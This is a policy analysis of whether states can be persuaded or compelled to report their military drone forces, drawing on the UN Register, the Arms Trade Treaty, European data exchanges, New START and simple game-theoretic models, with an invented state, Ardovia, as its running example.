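Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities on purpose. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that governments are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the rival may be unable to counter it. The paper is about "clandestine capabilities", which may become worthless once a rival learns about them. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a method of disabling the enemy's missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw.

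Austin Long describes the best example in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and believed the Soviets could easily make tracking harder. After the spy John Walker gave the secret away, the Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of their ability to track the submarines, and this time admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew why they needed them.

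*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts two other American decisions. In 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and it expected the Soviet air defence forces to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. But it kept quiet about an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet nuclear command, which the Soviets could have defeated fairly easily once they knew about it.

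By this reasoning, a state should hide much of what makes its drones effective. A rival that learned the K-2's control frequency could set its jammers to that frequency, perhaps within weeks, and Ardovia would have to modify 4,200 drones. If the rival obtained the targeting algorithm, it could test disguises on its own copy until the software mistook its tanks for something harmless. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes how stickers on a street sign can make image-recognition software mistake it for a different object, and reports a warning that an enemy could use the same trick to make a tank look like a delivery truck. Ardovia could retrain its software as fast as the rival found disguises, so the damage might not last, but in the first week of a war even a quick fix might come too late.

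Disclosing a weakness is dangerous when a state can't fix it quickly. If Ardovia reports that its factory depends on foreign engines, its rival can put pressure on the supplier, and Ardovia may need years to build an engine plant. The brief's Offense–Defense Cost Index would create a similar problem for defenders, because it would need figures for their stocks. Iran could read press estimates of how few Patriot interceptors Bahrain had left, but an official report would have removed any doubt.

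Green and Long treat disclosure as a choice a government makes separately for each capability. A compulsory reporting form would take that choice away. Answering a question about how its drones navigate might deprive a small power of its only advantage, while doing a large power no harm.

States could instead report what a weapon does and leave out how it works. Holmes (2020), responding to Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a state could show it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the technical data. Range and payload suit this approach well. However, governments can also use partial disclosure to mislead. In the 1980s the United States apparently fed the Soviets false details about stealth aircraft so that they would believe in the aircraft without learning how to detect them. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes another motive, which is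 to make rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand. Reports written for such purposes would add to the errors that reporting is supposed to correct.

The premise that disclosure does a state more good than harm therefore holds for the least sensitive entries on the form, such as drone types and testing procedures. A state with large or well-protected forces can reasonably report its national totals and production rates, but a weak state may be right to withhold them. Disclosing frequencies, algorithms, exact locations or known faults would do almost any state more harm than good.

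### Ways to disclose less

A state can divide its return into public and confidential tiers, as Ardovia does. This keeps sensitive facts from most readers but not from the rival government, which is usually the reader that matters. The other remedies are meant to limit what the rival can learn.

A state can reveal less about where to attack it by combining its regional figures into one national total. But if Ardovia declared 4,200 drones across its two regions, a rival whose spies had counted 1,600 in the south could subtract those and conclude that 2,600 were in the north.

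Ardovia could also delay its figures. It builds 1,800 drones in six months, so if it used none in that time, a six-month-old total would be 1,800 too low, an error of more than 40% of the declared figure. A delay that long protects Ardovia partly by making the report less accurate, but accuracy was the reason for reporting. Delay also does not protect facts that stay the same, such as a factory's location.

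A more ambitious remedy is to let a rival verify what it needs to know without exposing other secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* says this requires "demonstrable control," meaning that the observed state can limit what a monitor collects and confirm that the limit holds. Human inspectors don't meet this condition, because nobody can stop them from looking around or check what they remember. Drones are also poor monitors, because they can easily change course to look at something else. A fixed camera with a known field of view does better, but the monitoring state may have to explain how its equipment works, which it may also consider secret.

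Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether a state has complied. Inspectors from a neutral body could count Ardovia's drones and tell its rival only that the total was between 4,000 and 5,000. Both governments would have to trust the inspectors to be honest and to keep spies out, and the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gives states good reason to doubt them. The tamper-resistant processors proposed for AI chips would apply the same principle but require less trust in people.

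All these methods work best for narrow questions. A rival can learn whether Ardovia has more than 5,000 drones without learning anything else. But none of them can help if the rival wants to know how well Ardovia's targeting software would perform in a war, because that is the information Ardovia needs to keep secret.

### How the remedies can feed the problem

Daley argues that attempts to limit disclosure can set off a cycle that makes agreement harder. His example is a hypothetical treaty requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. This treaty is closer to the reporting proposal than Coe and Vaynman's model is, because it gives each side warning of what the other is doing without capping either side's capabilities.

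In Daley's account, each government fears what the other could infer from its data, so it releases less. The other side then becomes more doubtful that the declarations are complete. Politicians and officials who dislike the treaty use those doubts to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying that started the cycle.

AI speeds this up because it can extract more from the same data. Even a series of statements saying only that a laboratory had obeyed the rules could reveal the timing of its experiments. Someone could learn much more by combining them with power use, satellite images and job advertisements. Governments also have to consider what future software might find in old records. Drone returns have the same weakness. Five years of Ardovia's production figures, combined with shipping records, might show how long its factory can keep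 running after the engines stop arriving.

Better instruments would not necessarily end the argument, because governments also have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected a government's tolerance for uncertainty rather than a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

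Daley proposes slowing the cycle by giving any monitoring system "filterability", meaning that the observed state can check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Technical teams would measure how much the system leaks when its answers are combined with other data. They would also test possible ways of cheating under agreed rules, so that opponents could not treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the treaty was useless. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a determined state. He expects his remedies to slow the cycle but not stop it.

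No AI treaty exists on which to test this prediction, and the missile negotiations of the 1980s had the opposite outcome. The United States reduced its demands for access, and the two sides agreed on a treaty. The cycle may also be weaker for drones than for large training runs. A drone count can be wrong by a tenth and still be useful, so opponents of a drone register would find it harder to turn small doubts into large ones. Governments could make this harder still by agreeing on an acceptable margin of error before the first returns arrive. They could not do the same for targeting software, because it has no obvious unit in which to measure the error.

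## What voluntary and binding reporting systems have achieved

Governments have exchanged data on tanks, aircraft and missiles for decades, under arrangements ranging from voluntary reporting to treaties with inspectors. Making reporting mandatory seems to get more governments to file, but many file reports that are late, vague or confidential. The agreements that required the most detail worked well for years, then failed when relations between the main rivals broke down.

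### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The General Assembly set up the UN Register in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, in the hope that published figures on the arms trade would expose a dangerous build-up early. It asks every member to report by 31 May each year on its imports and exports in seven categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles. Governments may add their small-arms trade, their total holdings and what they buy from their own factories. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) found that only four states had reported these domestic purchases that year.

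UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says that 175 states have filed at least once and estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the arms trade by volume. Coverage is high despite modest participation because a few countries sell most of the weapons. According to Holtom and colleagues, 20 exporters accounted for 98% of the volume between 2012 and 2021, and most large exporters report regularly, often because their national law requires it. Sellers' returns also include sales to buyers that never file. A register of drone forces would lack this advantage, because no other country files a return on the drones a country builds for itself.

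Participation in the Register has fallen far from its peak. There were 124 returns in 2001, but by September 2022 only 41 states had reported on their trade in 2021. Most of the decline was in nil returns, in which a country states that it neither imported nor exported anything in the seven categories. These made up 59% of returns in 2000–2003 and 10% for 2020. Applying those shares to the two totals suggests that nil returns fell from about 73 to four, while returns that listed weapons fell from about 51 to 37. Small ministries had little reason to keep filing empty forms, but when they stop, neighbours can't tell whether a state bought nothing or has stopped reporting. In its review of the Register, the United Nations (2016) proposed a nil return that would stay valid for up to three years.

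The numbers have since recovered somewhat, though they depend on when the returns are counted. UNODA's yearbook gives 74 returns for 2023 and 65 for 2024, while a notice that UNODA (2026) sent to governments in February gives 71 for 2024 and 75 for 2025. Late returns probably explain the difference between the two figures for 2024. They made a bigger difference for 2021. Holtom and colleagues had found 41 returns for that year, but *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat, lists 65. Part of the recovery comes from the treaty, whose members can tick a box to have their treaty reports forwarded to the UN. Of the 70 treaty reports for 2025, 41 were forwarded this way.

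Returns may also lack detail. China and Russia have always given numbers for each category without naming the weapons. Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 but did not give the type, while Belarus specified that its four aircraft for Serbia were MiG-29 fighters. Vietnam's neighbours would have needed another source to learn what the 12 aircraft could do.

The most prominent case in which a return mattered concerned arms shipments to Kenya rather than the prevention of a war between states. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying weapons from Ukraine to Kenya. Ukraine had recently declared earlier deliveries of tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya, and investigators established that at least some weapons sent there had gone on to South Sudan. Because Ukraine's return was public, Kenyans could question their government about it, and other governments could raise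 it in private.

The UN also collects annual returns on military spending, and participation in that system is lower still. UNODA counted 57 returns in 2024, down from 63 the year before. Spending totals can show that a country is arming, but not which weapons it is buying. A budget line of $100 million could pay for 5,000 drones at $20,000 each or 25 Patriot interceptors.

### Which drones the Register misses

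The Register already covers some armed drones. The 2016 review recommended adding fixed-wing combat drones to category IV, which until then had covered only crewed combat aircraft. According to UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems*, that category now includes uncrewed aircraft that attack with missiles, bombs, guns or other weapons. Category V includes uncrewed helicopters and similar craft if they have an integrated system for aiming and firing. Neither category covers unarmed surveillance drones or quadcopters that drop grenades but lack such a system.

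One-way attack drones are harder to classify because the aircraft is the weapon. They may fit better among the missiles in category VII, which has long included remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of missiles and a range of at least 25 kilometres. A government that did not want to report them could argue that a drone following a programmed route is not remotely piloted.

Settling that argument would not help much, because the Register covers trade. Ardovia, the invented state in the specimen return, builds its own K-2 attack drones. The surveillance drones it sold are unarmed, and the engines it imports are not aircraft. If local workshops made its small armed drones and it bought no other major weapons abroad, Ardovia could truthfully file a nil return.

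Some drones would go unreported even if a country sold them. The Register's warship category covers vessels of at least 500 tonnes, and smaller ones that can launch missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. Ukraine's basic Magura V5 sea drone meets neither test, because it weighs about a tonne and attacks by ramming the target with explosive carried in its hull. García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025) examined this gap in *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a paper for the expert group then reviewing the Register. They explained that most uncrewed maritime systems fell outside the categories for technical reasons, so their sale went unreported.

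That group met in 2024 and 2025 and recommended, among other things, that reports name the model or type of each weapon, since a total for a whole category can hide large differences in capability (Costa and Holtom, 2026, *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*). This would make reports on drones much more useful, because a count alone reveals little about what the drones can do.

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 150 to none, with 25 abstentions, to adapt the Register's scope in line with the group's report. But the resolution kept reporting on holdings and domestic production voluntary, which leaves out most of what a neighbour would want to know about Ardovia. The next review is due in 2027–2028, and any proposal to go further will need support from governments that have doubts. Russia told the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025 that the Register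 was a key instrument of transparency but that Russia was sceptical about widening it, according to a United Nations transcript.

### The legal duty in the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which entered into force in December 2014, made reporting much the same information mandatory for its parties. Under Article 13(3) (reproduced in Stimson Center, 2025), each party must report annually on its imports and exports of small arms and of weapons in the Register's seven categories. Reports "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information", and each government decides what that covers.

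By 27 August 2026, 70 of the 115 parties required to report for 2025 (61%) had done so. About 30% of those reports were available only to other parties, so roughly 49 governments (43% of those required to report) had reported publicly.

Compliance dropped early and then stayed at around three parties in five. Nijs gives the reporting rate at the first treaty conference after each year, which was 72% for 2015, the first year, and has moved between 54% and 64% since. Comparing the current rate for 2015, which is 87%, with that for 2025 would exaggerate the decline, because some reports for 2015 arrived long after the deadline and some for 2025 are still to come.

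The number of public reports was the same for 2024 as for 2015, at 54, although the number of governments required to report had risen from 61 to 113. The parties filed 58 reports for 2015, including five that were not yet due, and kept four of the 58 confidential. For 2024 they filed 78 and kept 24 confidential.

The reports have also become less detailed. Researchers at the ATT Monitor, an independent project that reads every public report, call a report meaningfully transparent if it is public, lists weapons by type, names the trading partners, gives numbers or values, and makes clear whether these refer to licences or deliveries. They said at the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* that almost half the reports for 2015 met this standard, but only 26 parties, or 23%, met it for 2024. Costa and Holtom found that seven states always merge their small-arms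 figures in ways that hide details such as the buyer, and 17 more have done so at least once.

Confidentiality is less of a problem for the drone proposal than for the campaigners who read these reports, because the proposal only requires that rival governments can see them. China's and Brazil's reports for 2024, for example, are closed to researchers but open to the other parties. Missing detail is a bigger problem, because a foreign ministry learns no more from a vague total than a journalist does.

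States may have a particular reason to be vague about drones, because totals for one-way attack drones and interceptors, like those for missiles, show an enemy how long the buyer could keep firing. Costa and Holtom note that Sweden leaves the number of missiles out of its treaty reports and has done the same in the UN Register for decades.

Many of the countries that matter most are also not parties to the treaty, including Russia, Iran, the United States, Israel and Turkey, which all make or use large numbers of armed drones. For 2024 the Monitor's researchers counted about 500,000 exports of major weapons in the public reports but only 30,000 imports, because many of the largest importers are outside the treaty. Other governments usually have only the seller's figure for a sale. If the buyer reported too, they could compare the two figures and ask about any difference.

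### Data exchanges in Europe

The Vienna Document is only politically binding, but reports under it reveal far more than those under the Arms Trade Treaty. European and North American governments adopted it in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. Every December, the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) are supposed to send each other a unit-by-unit description of their land and air forces, including locations, troop numbers and major equipment. The document has no separate heading for drones.

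Members also give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invite observers if it reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Each must accept up to three inspections a year on its territory, as well as visits to check the declared units. A government worried about a neighbour's unusual military activity can demand an explanation, which the neighbour must give within 48 hours.

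States could avoid some obligations by declaring exercises just below the thresholds. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, 300 below the level at which they would have had to invite observers. Many Western estimates were several times higher. Exercises held without advance notice to the troops involved are also exempt from the requirement to notify other states 42 days ahead. A rule requiring notice of any flight of 250 or more drones would encourage the same behaviour, because a commander could fly 240 or report one exercise as three smaller ones.

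In February 2022, Ukraine used the 48-hour rule to ask Russia to explain the forces near its border. Russia did not answer, stayed away from the meeting that followed, and invaded on 24 February. Satellite images had shown the build-up for months, so Ukraine and its partners already had a count of the tanks. Russia's silence was some evidence of its intentions, but it had dismissed questions before without invading. Russia later stopped sending its annual data, though most of the other participating states still exchange theirs.

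NATO and the Soviet bloc signed the legally binding Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It limited each side to 20,000 tanks and also capped armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each year the parties exchanged data on their holdings by unit and location. Inspectors could visit declared sites at short notice and, in some cases, look elsewhere. The parties destroyed more than 50,000 weapons in the first few years.

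The first exchange of data under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe led to a dispute that is directly relevant to drone reports. Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the treaty's area. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy as coastal defence units and claimed that their equipment didn't count. Western governments compared the Soviet declaration with their own intelligence, objected, and held up ratification until June 1991, when Moscow agreed to count the divisions' equipment. The declaration helped because Western governments could check it against other information and withhold ratification until Moscow corrected it.

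Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in December 2007, after a long dispute over NATO's enlargement and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova, and accepted no inspections under the treaty from then on. It formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members suspended the treaty in response. Russia kept up its information exchanges under the Vienna Document, which is not legally binding, for more than a decade after it stopped applying CFE. The document set no ceilings on Russian forces, which probably made it easier for Russia to accept.

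### New START

New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had the most exact reporting system. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year the two governments exchanged full data on their missiles, bombers and launchers. Between exchanges, they notified each other whenever a missile changed status or moved between bases, usually within days, and they sent more than 25,000 of these notices. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, in which its inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads.

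The New START data exchange kept working after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and through years of hostility. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that Ukraine had used drones, with Western help, to attack bases for Russia's long-range bombers, and that Americans now wanted to inspect such bases. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sending its own data and notices in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

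Putin may have had other motives, since the war in Ukraine had already wrecked relations. But his complaint is a clear example of the trade-off between transparency and security, and cheap drones had made it more plausible. Showing a base to an inspector is fairly safe when only a nuclear missile could threaten it, but riskier when a third country can reach it with drones and the inspector's government is helping that country.

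Russia did say it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Those notices reveal little about how to attack the missiles, and they protect the sender as well as the recipient, because a misread test launch could start a nuclear war. Ardovia's notice before a drone exercise is more like these launch notices than like New START's inventories.

### The Inter-American convention

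The lesser-known Inter-American Convention on Transparency in Conventional Weapons Acquisitions, in force since November 2002, comes closest to what the drone proposal would need in one respect. Its parties must notify the Organization of American States within 90 days whenever their armed forces take new weapons into service, whether they bought the weapons abroad or made them at home. They must also report imports and exports annually. The convention uses the Register's seven categories.

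Under such a rule, Ardovia could not file its nil return if the K-2 counted as an aircraft or a missile, because it would have to declare new K-2s within three months. However, nobody inspects the notices, and a notice of new weapons doesn't show how many old ones remain. About half the countries of the Americas are parties to the convention. The United States, which has by far the largest armed forces in the region, signed it but never ratified it.

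### The systems side by side

| System | Legal force | What states report | Checking | Participation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | Voluntary | Arms trade each year; holdings optional | None, though buyers' and sellers' returns can be compared | 75 returns in 2025 | Running; next review 2027–2028 |
| UN military spending report | Voluntary | Spending each year | None | 57 returns in 2024 | Running |
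| Arms Trade Treaty | Treaty | Arms trade each year | No inspections | 61% of reports for 2025 filed by August 2026 | Running; many reports confidential |
| Inter-American convention | Treaty | Arms trade each year; new weapons within 90 days | No inspections | About half the countries of the Americas | In force |
| Vienna Document | Political | Forces each year; notice of exercises | Inspections and visits | 57 states | Running without Russian data |
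| CFE | Treaty | Holdings by unit each year | Frequent inspections | 30 states | Russia out, NATO members suspended |
| New START | Treaty | Nuclear forces twice a year; frequent notices | 18 inspections a year for each side | Two states | Expired |

Legally binding reporting systems do not always require more detail than voluntary ones. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty have a legal duty to report but can satisfy it with very little information, while the Vienna Document, which is not legally binding, required much more. Whether an agreement limits weapons is a better predictor of how much detail it requires. CFE and New START had the strictest data exchanges, and both set ceilings on weapons. Each side wanted the data to check whether the other was keeping to those ceilings. The drone proposal sets no ceilings, so it would not give governments this reason to want the data.

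### Whether the duty made the difference

States choose which treaties to join, so those that accept a duty to report may be the ones that would have reported anyway. Suppose that 70 of the 193 UN members would report under any system and the rest under none. If 62 of those 70 joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which has 118 parties, 53% of its parties would report, compared with 11% of the states outside it. The treaty would look very effective even though it had not changed any government's behavior.

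Jana von Stein made this point about treaties in general in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She studied an agreement in which members of the International Monetary Fund promise not to restrict certain payments. Much of the agreement's apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for the conditions that had led governments to sign it.

Small arms provide a better test, because the same governments were required to report to one body and invited to report to another at the same time. In the Arms Trade Treaty's first year of reporting, 58 parties reported their small-arms trade to the treaty secretariat, while only 23 UN members reported theirs to the UN's voluntary Register. At least 35 governments therefore reported under the treaty but not to the Register. Their general attitude to openness can't explain the difference, because the same governments submitted one report and not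 the other in the same year.

Other factors may explain part of the difference. The treaty was new and had recently received political attention, whereas the UN treated small arms as an optional extra. Treaty reports could also be confidential, though only four were at first. Still, the difference is the strongest evidence in the record that requiring governments to report gets them to do so. Costa and Holtom add that nine African states had reported small-arms transfers to the UN at least once before 2015, and eight more have reported since the treaty came into force.

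The evidence is much weaker for the reports that would matter most. All 35 governments were disclosing trade that a partner already knew about, and none had to give a rival an inventory of its forces. Since they had already decided to join, the comparison can't show what would happen if an unwilling government were required to report.

The Dayton peace deal, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, obliged the former enemies in the Balkans to negotiate limits on heavy weapons. The agreement they signed in Florence in June 1996 was modelled on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), with annual data exchanges and inspections, and it has outlasted CFE. These governments had fought each other until a few months earlier and would hardly have volunteered for it. But NATO had tens of thousands of troops in Bosnia at the time, and most of the countries later wanted to join NATO or the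 European Union, so the data exchange explains only part of the agreement's success.

Russia left CFE and suspended New START when its relations with the West were already bad, so these cases don't show that the loss of data caused the hostility. The data exchanges also shouldn't get credit for the calm of the 1990s, when Russia's army was shrinking and its government wanted Western loans. But because New START was legally binding, Russia had to announce its suspension, and Washington could respond within weeks. A state can stop reporting to the UN Register without announcing it, and for months other governments can't tell whether it has quit or is just late.

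### Effects on crises and war

Filing rates measure whether governments report, but not whether reporting makes anyone safer. Dan Lindley's *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007) is the main attempt to trace that effect. Lindley examined the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers met to manage crises after 1815, and UN peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. In each case he looked for evidence that an institution had supplied information the parties didn't have, and that the information had changed what they did.

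UN monitors in buffer zones found it surprisingly hard to add to what the two sides knew. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria had their own ways of watching each other, and lightly armed UN patrols were unlikely to tell either army much more. UN missions did better in Namibia and Cambodia, where they helped to run elections after long wars. People there had few sources they trusted, and the missions could refute dangerous rumours. Cambodian voters, for example, heard on UN radio that their ballots would be secret. The great powers could also make their intentions clearer at their meetings, though they sometimes conveyed threats.

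None of these cases involved an annual declaration of weapons, so they bear on the drone proposal only indirectly. They suggest that a declaration's usefulness depends on how much the reader already knows. The United States would learn little from a Chinese declaration of large drone bases that it already photographs every day. A small country with no satellites of its own might learn a good deal from a neighbour's declaration, but would also be the least able to verify it.

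## How states could be persuaded or compelled to report

No one can fine a government for failing to report, so a reporting duty will last only if the governments whose participation matters gain from it or lose something they value by refusing. Filing a declaration may hurt small countries the most, even though they may also learn the most from what their neighbours declare.

### What four kinds of state gain and lose

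A country that leads in drones learns fairly little from other states' reports, because its satellites and spies already provide much of the same information. Its own report may also show rivals what to copy. But it can publish the total number of drones it has at little risk, and a large number may deter adversaries.

A state that lags behind its rivals has more to learn from reporting, because it wants to know how far behind it is. Its own report could expose a weakness, as the Admiralty feared Britain's would in 1932. The report could also reassure a stronger rival that might otherwise attack before the gap closed.

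A public list of sales is free advertising for a drone exporter. But some customers want their purchases kept private and may turn to a seller that doesn't report. An exporter that supplies a country under an arms embargo also has a reason not to report.

A small state under threat badly wants to know what forces are across the border, but if it reported its own, an invader could work out how long its drones would last. It has more reason to report if it has the support of a powerful ally, or if its force is strong enough to make an invader hesitate.

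### When reciprocal reporting lasts

Suppose a state gains 3 units a year from reading a rival's return and loses 1 by filing its own. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A stays silent** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If two states have only one chance to exchange reports, each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. So neither reports, although both would prefer that both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

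Repetition can solve it. If each state reports for as long as the other does, a state that stops gains 1 unit this year and loses 2 in every later year. Let *b* be the value of reading the rival's return, *c* the cost of filing one's own, and *δ* the weight a government gives next year compared with this year. Reporting continues when:

$$\delta \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

In the table this ratio is one third, so even a rather impatient government would keep reporting. If the burden of filing were 2.5 instead of 1, the government would have to weigh next year at least 83% as heavily as this year to keep reporting. If the burden were more than 3, no amount of patience would be enough.

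The figures below are invented, but they show how the four kinds of state might differ.

| State | Value of reading returns | Cost of filing | Weight needed on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.5 | 1 | 67% |
| Laggard | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Exporter with lawful customers | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Small state under threat | 3 | 4 | Never reports |

An exchange between two states lasts only if both states' thresholds are met. An exchange between a leader and a laggard would therefore have to meet the leader's threshold of 67%, even though the laggard's is lower.

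The weight a government gives next year also depends on how likely another exchange of reports is. If it sees a 70% chance of war before the next report, that weight can be at most 0.3, which is too low to sustain reporting even between the pair in the first table. Reciprocal reporting is therefore likely to collapse when states most need the information, shortly before a war.

False returns are a bigger threat than missing ones, because a missing return is obvious. Suppose a false return reveals nothing and has a chance *q* of being exposed each year. The weight needed then rises to *c*/(*qb* + (1 − *q*)*c*). With the original costs and a one in five chance of exposure, the weight needed is 71% instead of 33%.

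The only way a state can punish a rival for not reporting is to withhold its own report. The United States did this to Russia under New START, but a government that publishes its figures can't withhold them from one state alone. Reciprocity therefore works better for confidential reports than for public ones. It also works better between two states than among fifty, where a government that withholds its report to punish one state also deprives 48 others of it.

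### A treaty outside the usual forums

Willing governments could negotiate a new treaty requiring each party to report to a small secretariat. Their best precedent is the ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In November 2006, six countries asked the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for a mandate to negotiate limits on these weapons. More than 25 governments supported the request, according to the Swiss government, but the parties agreed only to hold discussions. Norway and others then negotiated a separate treaty, which governments adopted in 2008 and which requires parties to report their remaining stocks every year. The Permanent Mission of Switzerland's *Lausanne declaration on cluster munitions* counts 123 countries as committed to its goals.

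The United States, Russia and China did not join the ban. A ban can still do some good without them, because its members stop using the weapon and may make others ashamed to use it. Such absences do more damage to a reporting treaty. If Ardovia filed a report and its rival did not, Ardovia would get the worst outcome in the table, because it would disclose its own capabilities and learn nothing about its rival's. The treaty could avoid this by taking effect between two rivals only once both had joined, but then it might never take effect between the pairs that need it.

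### A protocol to the weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The amended mines protocol of 1996 already requires its members to report annually on matters such as mine clearance, training and national laws. Drone reporting could follow that model, although the mines protocol doesn't require them to disclose how many mines they own.

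Autonomous weapons have been on the convention's agenda for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, its parties gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties left open whether the text will be binding. Many governments, led by a bloc of seven that included Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for a binding protocol. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so objections from a few military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate one.

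The United States preferred voluntary norms. At the March session it also resisted fixed thresholds for human control that might constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. In September its delegate said Russia saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia was still willing to continue talks and described the convention as the best place for them.

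Support for binding rules is broad elsewhere. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate from the draft by the Group of Governmental Experts, 70 of them parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and 130 that had at some time backed a binding instrument. That majority could write its own treaty, but it can't outvote Russia or the United States in Geneva, because the convention works by consensus.

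Even a binding protocol might not require states to report to each other. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, encourages governments to exchange their practices for legally reviewing weapons, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. The draft would also require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may break the laws of war. A state could meet this requirement with reports that never leave its own defence ministry. The requirement also would not cover an autonomous drone that strayed across a border without breaking those laws.

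The text the experts adopted in September 2026 does not seem stronger. Their chair's summary covers human control, risk reduction and accountability but does not mention data exchange. Austria complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. Critics who wanted a stricter text were not asking for reports either. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to striking objects that are military by nature.

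These priorities follow from the convention's purpose, which is to protect people in war. The draft's definition of an autonomous weapon is poorly suited to judging a neighbour's strength. It would cover Ardovia's K-2, because the K-2 can select and attack a target without an operator's help, but not a remotely piloted drone with the same range and warhead, or software that only recommends targets.

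### A duty from the Security Council

The Security Council can bind every UN member at once. In April 2004, after the exposure of a nuclear smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A committee collects reports on what states have done, and more than 180 governments have sent at least one.

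UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a weaker model for mandatory reporting than it looks. The Council "decides" that states must have laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, but it only "calls upon" them to report, its usual wording for a request. The reports also cover laws and border controls, so no permanent member had to disclose its own arsenal. Some governments still objected at the time that fifteen states were legislating for the whole world.

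A UN Security Council resolution requiring states to report on their drones would need nine of the fifteen votes, and any one of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain could veto it. These five are among the states whose military AI most worries others. They could instead pass a resolution that exempted themselves, but a neighbour of Russia or China would gain little from a system without Russian or Chinese reports.

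The Council would be more likely to agree on a narrower duty to report thefts of attack drones and transfers to armed groups, because all five permanent members have some interest in keeping such weapons from groups that attack them. Agreement would still be hard if a permanent member regarded a group as an ally or wanted to protect the government supplying it.

### Access in return for reports

Countries that sell drones, engines or advanced chips could refuse to supply governments that do not report. If access to these goods were worth 2 units a year in the first payoff table, a state that reported would get 1 instead of −1 if its rival stayed silent, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival also reported. Reporting would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. This is the most direct way to change the payoffs because it doesn't require states to be patient or to trust each other.

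Nuclear trade provides the precedent for making exports conditional on transparency. Since 1992 the main exporters, who coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries without international safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and keeps part of its programme outside safeguards. The United States wanted closer relations with India, and exporters wanted access to its large market. Governments that sell drones would face similar temptations to make exceptions.

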